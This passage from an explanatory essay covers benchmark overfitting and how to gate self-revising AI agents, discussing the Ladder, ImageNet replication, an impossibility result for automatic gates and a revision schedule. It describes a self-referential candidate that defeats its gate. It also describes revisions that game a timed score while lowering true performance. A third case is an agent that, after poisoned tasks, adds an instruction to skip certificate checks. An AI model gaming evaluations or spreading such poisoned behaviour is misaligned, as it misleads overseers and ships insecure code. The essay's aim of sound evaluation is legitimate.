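The proof depends on the program revealing little. With a step of five points, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many judges the company submits. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and each history leads to one sequence of submissions. Blum and Hardt apply a standard bound on sampling error to every submission in every possible history. They conclude that the displayed score differs from the best true score by at most about (log k/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about (log k/n)^(1/2).

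This is a large improvement on √(k/n) when there are many submissions, but the guarantee needs a lot of data. With a step of five points and 1,000 submissions, the formula requires about 50,000 labels to guarantee with 95% confidence that the displayed score is within 10 points of the truth, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a company with 200 labels.

The rule is still useful if the step is large compared with the standard error. With a step of five points, 200 labels and 50 judges whose true accuracy is 80%, at least one judge would score above 85% by luck about three times in four. With 800 labels, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

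A second version of the Ladder sets its step size automatically, accepting a submission only if it improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against this version on 4,000 labels. Its displayed score stayed within the error that picking the best of many random submissions would produce, while an ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition on the platform Kaggle, and the Ladder barely changed the top ten. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay mainly shows that the rule does no harm.

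A company can defeat the Ladder by giving each team its own. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five teams that share their results would need about five times as many labels, so the company should keep one stored score for all of them.

### How much overfitting people have found

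These are worst cases, and the best-known study of a real benchmark found much less harm. Researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years, and had often tuned them on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set than on the original.

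The drop could have three causes. The classifiers might have overfitted to the old images, the new images might be harder, or the new sample might be unlucky. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. Instead, new accuracy followed the line

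new = 1.11 × old − 20.2%.

AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old test and 44.0% on the new one, while the best classifier scored 82.9% and 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

The new test set had a selection problem of its own. The replication had matched the difficulty of the two sets using how often people agreed that an image matched its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) re-examined this measurement in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Noise in the measurement makes some images look clearer than they are, much as a small label set makes some judges look better than they are. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point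 drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

A later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little evidence of severe overfitting, according to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), although Dwork and colleagues had written in 2014 that the competitions frequently revealed significant overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, researchers who use a test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that test-set attacks are less effective when there are many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, whereas accept-or-reject labels have only two.

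Evaluators of language-model agents should not rely too much on ImageNet's example. Their test sets are often tiny, an automated search can try hundreds of revisions in a few days, and a reviser who reads the logs of failed runs learns far more than one who sees only the score.

In a deliberate stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a program repeatedly revised how a language model selected evidence and used its memory on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The program used the same 20 questions to propose revisions and to decide whether to accept them. Over five repetitions, the average score on those questions rose by 24.4 points, diverging from the gain on 100 separate test questions.

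Wahi reports a more encouraging case, in which an optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. If two held-out cases changed from fail to pass and none changed back, the result is weak evidence of a real improvement, because two changes that were equally likely to go either way would both be improvements a quarter of the time. Wahi's other holdouts had only four to eight cases, and he accepts that they reveal little beyond gross failure.

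A steady rise in a system's best grade can be partly luck. In the main run of *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system called AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of itself and accepted seven, raising its grade from 0.703 to 0.778. If the original and all 99 rewrites were equally good and their grades differed only by chance, we would still expect 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, of the rewrites to beat every earlier grade. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3.

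The gains weren't necessarily luck. Most rewrites probably make an agent worse, in which case chance would produce fewer new high scores, and the final grade was also above the 0.749 of an agent designed by people. But the number of accepted rewrites is not good evidence of progress. The researchers say this record isn't meant to show improvement beyond the benchmark used for selection, which they test separately on other benchmarks.

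### Why no automatic gate is always right

An automatic gate, a program that accepts or rejects proposed revisions, would have a limit even if unlimited labels removed sampling error. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that if the proposals may be any programs, no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof needs only one task. A program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops with the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current agent stops with a wrong answer, so it scores 0, and a candidate begins by running the gate on itself. The candidate then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it.

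The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects this candidate, because the candidate is a real improvement exactly when the gate rejects it. A program can contain its own description in the way this requires, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide every question about what other programs do.

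Randomness doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose a gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate. Since it always finishes, another program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a gate that is always right and uses no randomness, which the theorem rules out.

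Keeping the gate secret doesn't restore it either. Secrecy can stop someone from building the bad candidate, but that candidate remains possible. Secrecy also weakens over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate that changes over time has a bad candidate for each of its possible states.

A gate with only one of the two properties is easy to build. It can avoid accepting bad revisions by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a more useful example of the first kind. It rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad rewrite, but it must miss infinitely many good ones. One reason is that a proof of improvement may have to show that the old program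 would run forever, and no proof system can show this in every case where it is true.

The theorem is a worst-case result and gives no error rate, so a particular gate might be right about every patch it receives. The theorem also doesn't apply to gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a program that must always finish. Human review might therefore do better, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, says that reliance on outside human oversight compromises the "self" in self-improvement. That may matter for classifying a system, but it isn't a reason to remove people from its evaluation.

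### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues also show how to recover the guarantee in a limited form. The gate considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for a fixed time. It can then find an improvement whenever the candidates include one, and it never accepts anything else. The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit, so it times out and scores 0.

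But "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of revisions that raises this timed score in every round while lowering the true one. Here is their construction for four tasks, where "slow" means that the program gives the right answer after the limit:

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
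| Original | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | 0 | 4 |
| First revision | Fast | Slow | Slow | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Second revision | Fast | Fast | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each of the two revisions makes one task faster and breaks another, and the gate accepts both because they meet its standard. This can happen without anyone cheating or knowing how the gate works. A company could produce the same pattern by rewarding a coding agent for passing tests within ten minutes, if quick patches gradually replaced careful ones.

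The survey of agentic systems recommends a common safeguard, which is to report how often a new version fails tasks that the old one solved. This measure would miss the problem here because the original version solved nothing under the time limit, so neither revision appears to have lost anything. The loss appears under a longer limit, where the original solves all four tasks and the second revision solves only two. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed limit for routine decisions and an occasional evaluation with a longer one.

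Small losses can add up over repeated revisions. Suppose a check accepts any revision that scores at most one point lower on a safety test than the previous version. Twelve revisions could then lower the score by 12 points without breaking the rule. Also limiting the total drop from the original version would prevent this.

### A schedule for revisions

The company with the coding agent could turn these results into a schedule for replacing its judge. Suppose it has 2,000 patches with human labels. At 20 minutes each, the labels took about 670 hours. It could divide them at random as follows:

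| Set | Labels | What the developers see | When they may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 600 | Everything | At any time |
| Gate | 600 | Ladder scores, in steps of four points | For up to 12 candidates a quarter |
| First reserve | 400 | Whether the new judge passed | Once, at the end of the first quarter |
| Second reserve | 400 | Whether the new judge passed | Once, at the end of the second quarter |

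The developers read the practice cases, find out why the judge failed, and rewrite its prompt. They send only finished candidates to the gate. If the current judge scores 80% and 12 candidates are no better, the chance that at least one scores above 84% by luck is about 6%. With 50 candidates, the chance rises to about 23%, so limiting the number of candidates matters as much as requiring a 4-point improvement.

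At the end of the quarter, someone outside the team tests the leading candidate against the current judge on the reserve set. With 400 labels, a paired test will usually detect a four-point improvement if the two judges seldom disagree. If the candidate fails, the company keeps its current judge and doesn't test other candidates on the same labels.

The reserve reports only pass or fail because each further detail makes later use less reliable. Dwork and colleagues show that after k yes-or-no answers, the probability of a false pass can be up to 2^k times what it would be on new data. In the worst case, a 1% risk could become 8% after three answers and 32% after five. An exact score on 400 labels has 401 possible values, so a single score could remove the guarantee completely.

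Quarterly replacement is a compromise between leaving a faulty judge in use for too long and using up labels too quickly. The Red Queen Gödel Machine widens its checkpoint intervals as the search continues, so it compares judges less often and saves both labels and computing time. A company should also allow urgent corrections between the regular dates, for example if the judge starts to accept empty patches, and count each one towards the limit on candidates.

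Later revisions need more evaluation than earlier ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers an agent whose reward is already close to the maximum. If u is the remaining gap, a number of evaluations proportional to about 1/u² is enough to confirm a further improvement, and in the worst case no method can do with fewer than about 1/u. When the gap shrinks from 20% to 5%, a company should expect to need between 4 and 16 times as many evaluations. If it can't run that many, it can test several small revisions together.

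The company can run the longer evaluation on the same dates as the reserve test, giving the original agent and the current one ten times the usual time limit and having engineers read some of the resulting patches. It should also choose additional dates at random, because an agent or its developers could otherwise prepare for the regular ones. According to Moser and colleagues, it is an open question how fast drift can grow when proposals adapt to such a schedule.

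The company should also decide in advance when to retire each set. A reserve set becomes practice material as soon as it has been used. The company should retire the gate set when its labels leak, when a second judge passes it but then fails a reserve set, or when the agent's patches no longer resemble the labelled ones. Thresholdout's budget works like the second condition. Replacing one reserve set per quarter takes about 133 hours of labelling. The company should label recent patches for each new set.

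The survey of agentic systems recommends that companies publish the score after every revision, the total budget, and results on separate tasks, instead of only the best score. They should also include the rejected candidates. An outside reader who sees only that a judge scored 86% can't tell whether that was the first attempt or the best of 50.

Retiring a faulty set may not undo its effects. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an agent that revises its own code and its method of revising. Researchers planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in the agent's benchmark. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, and its successors wrote insecure code even after further revision on a clean benchmark. When the company finds that a set was faulty, it should therefore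 return to the last version it accepted before using that set and retest the later revisions one by one.
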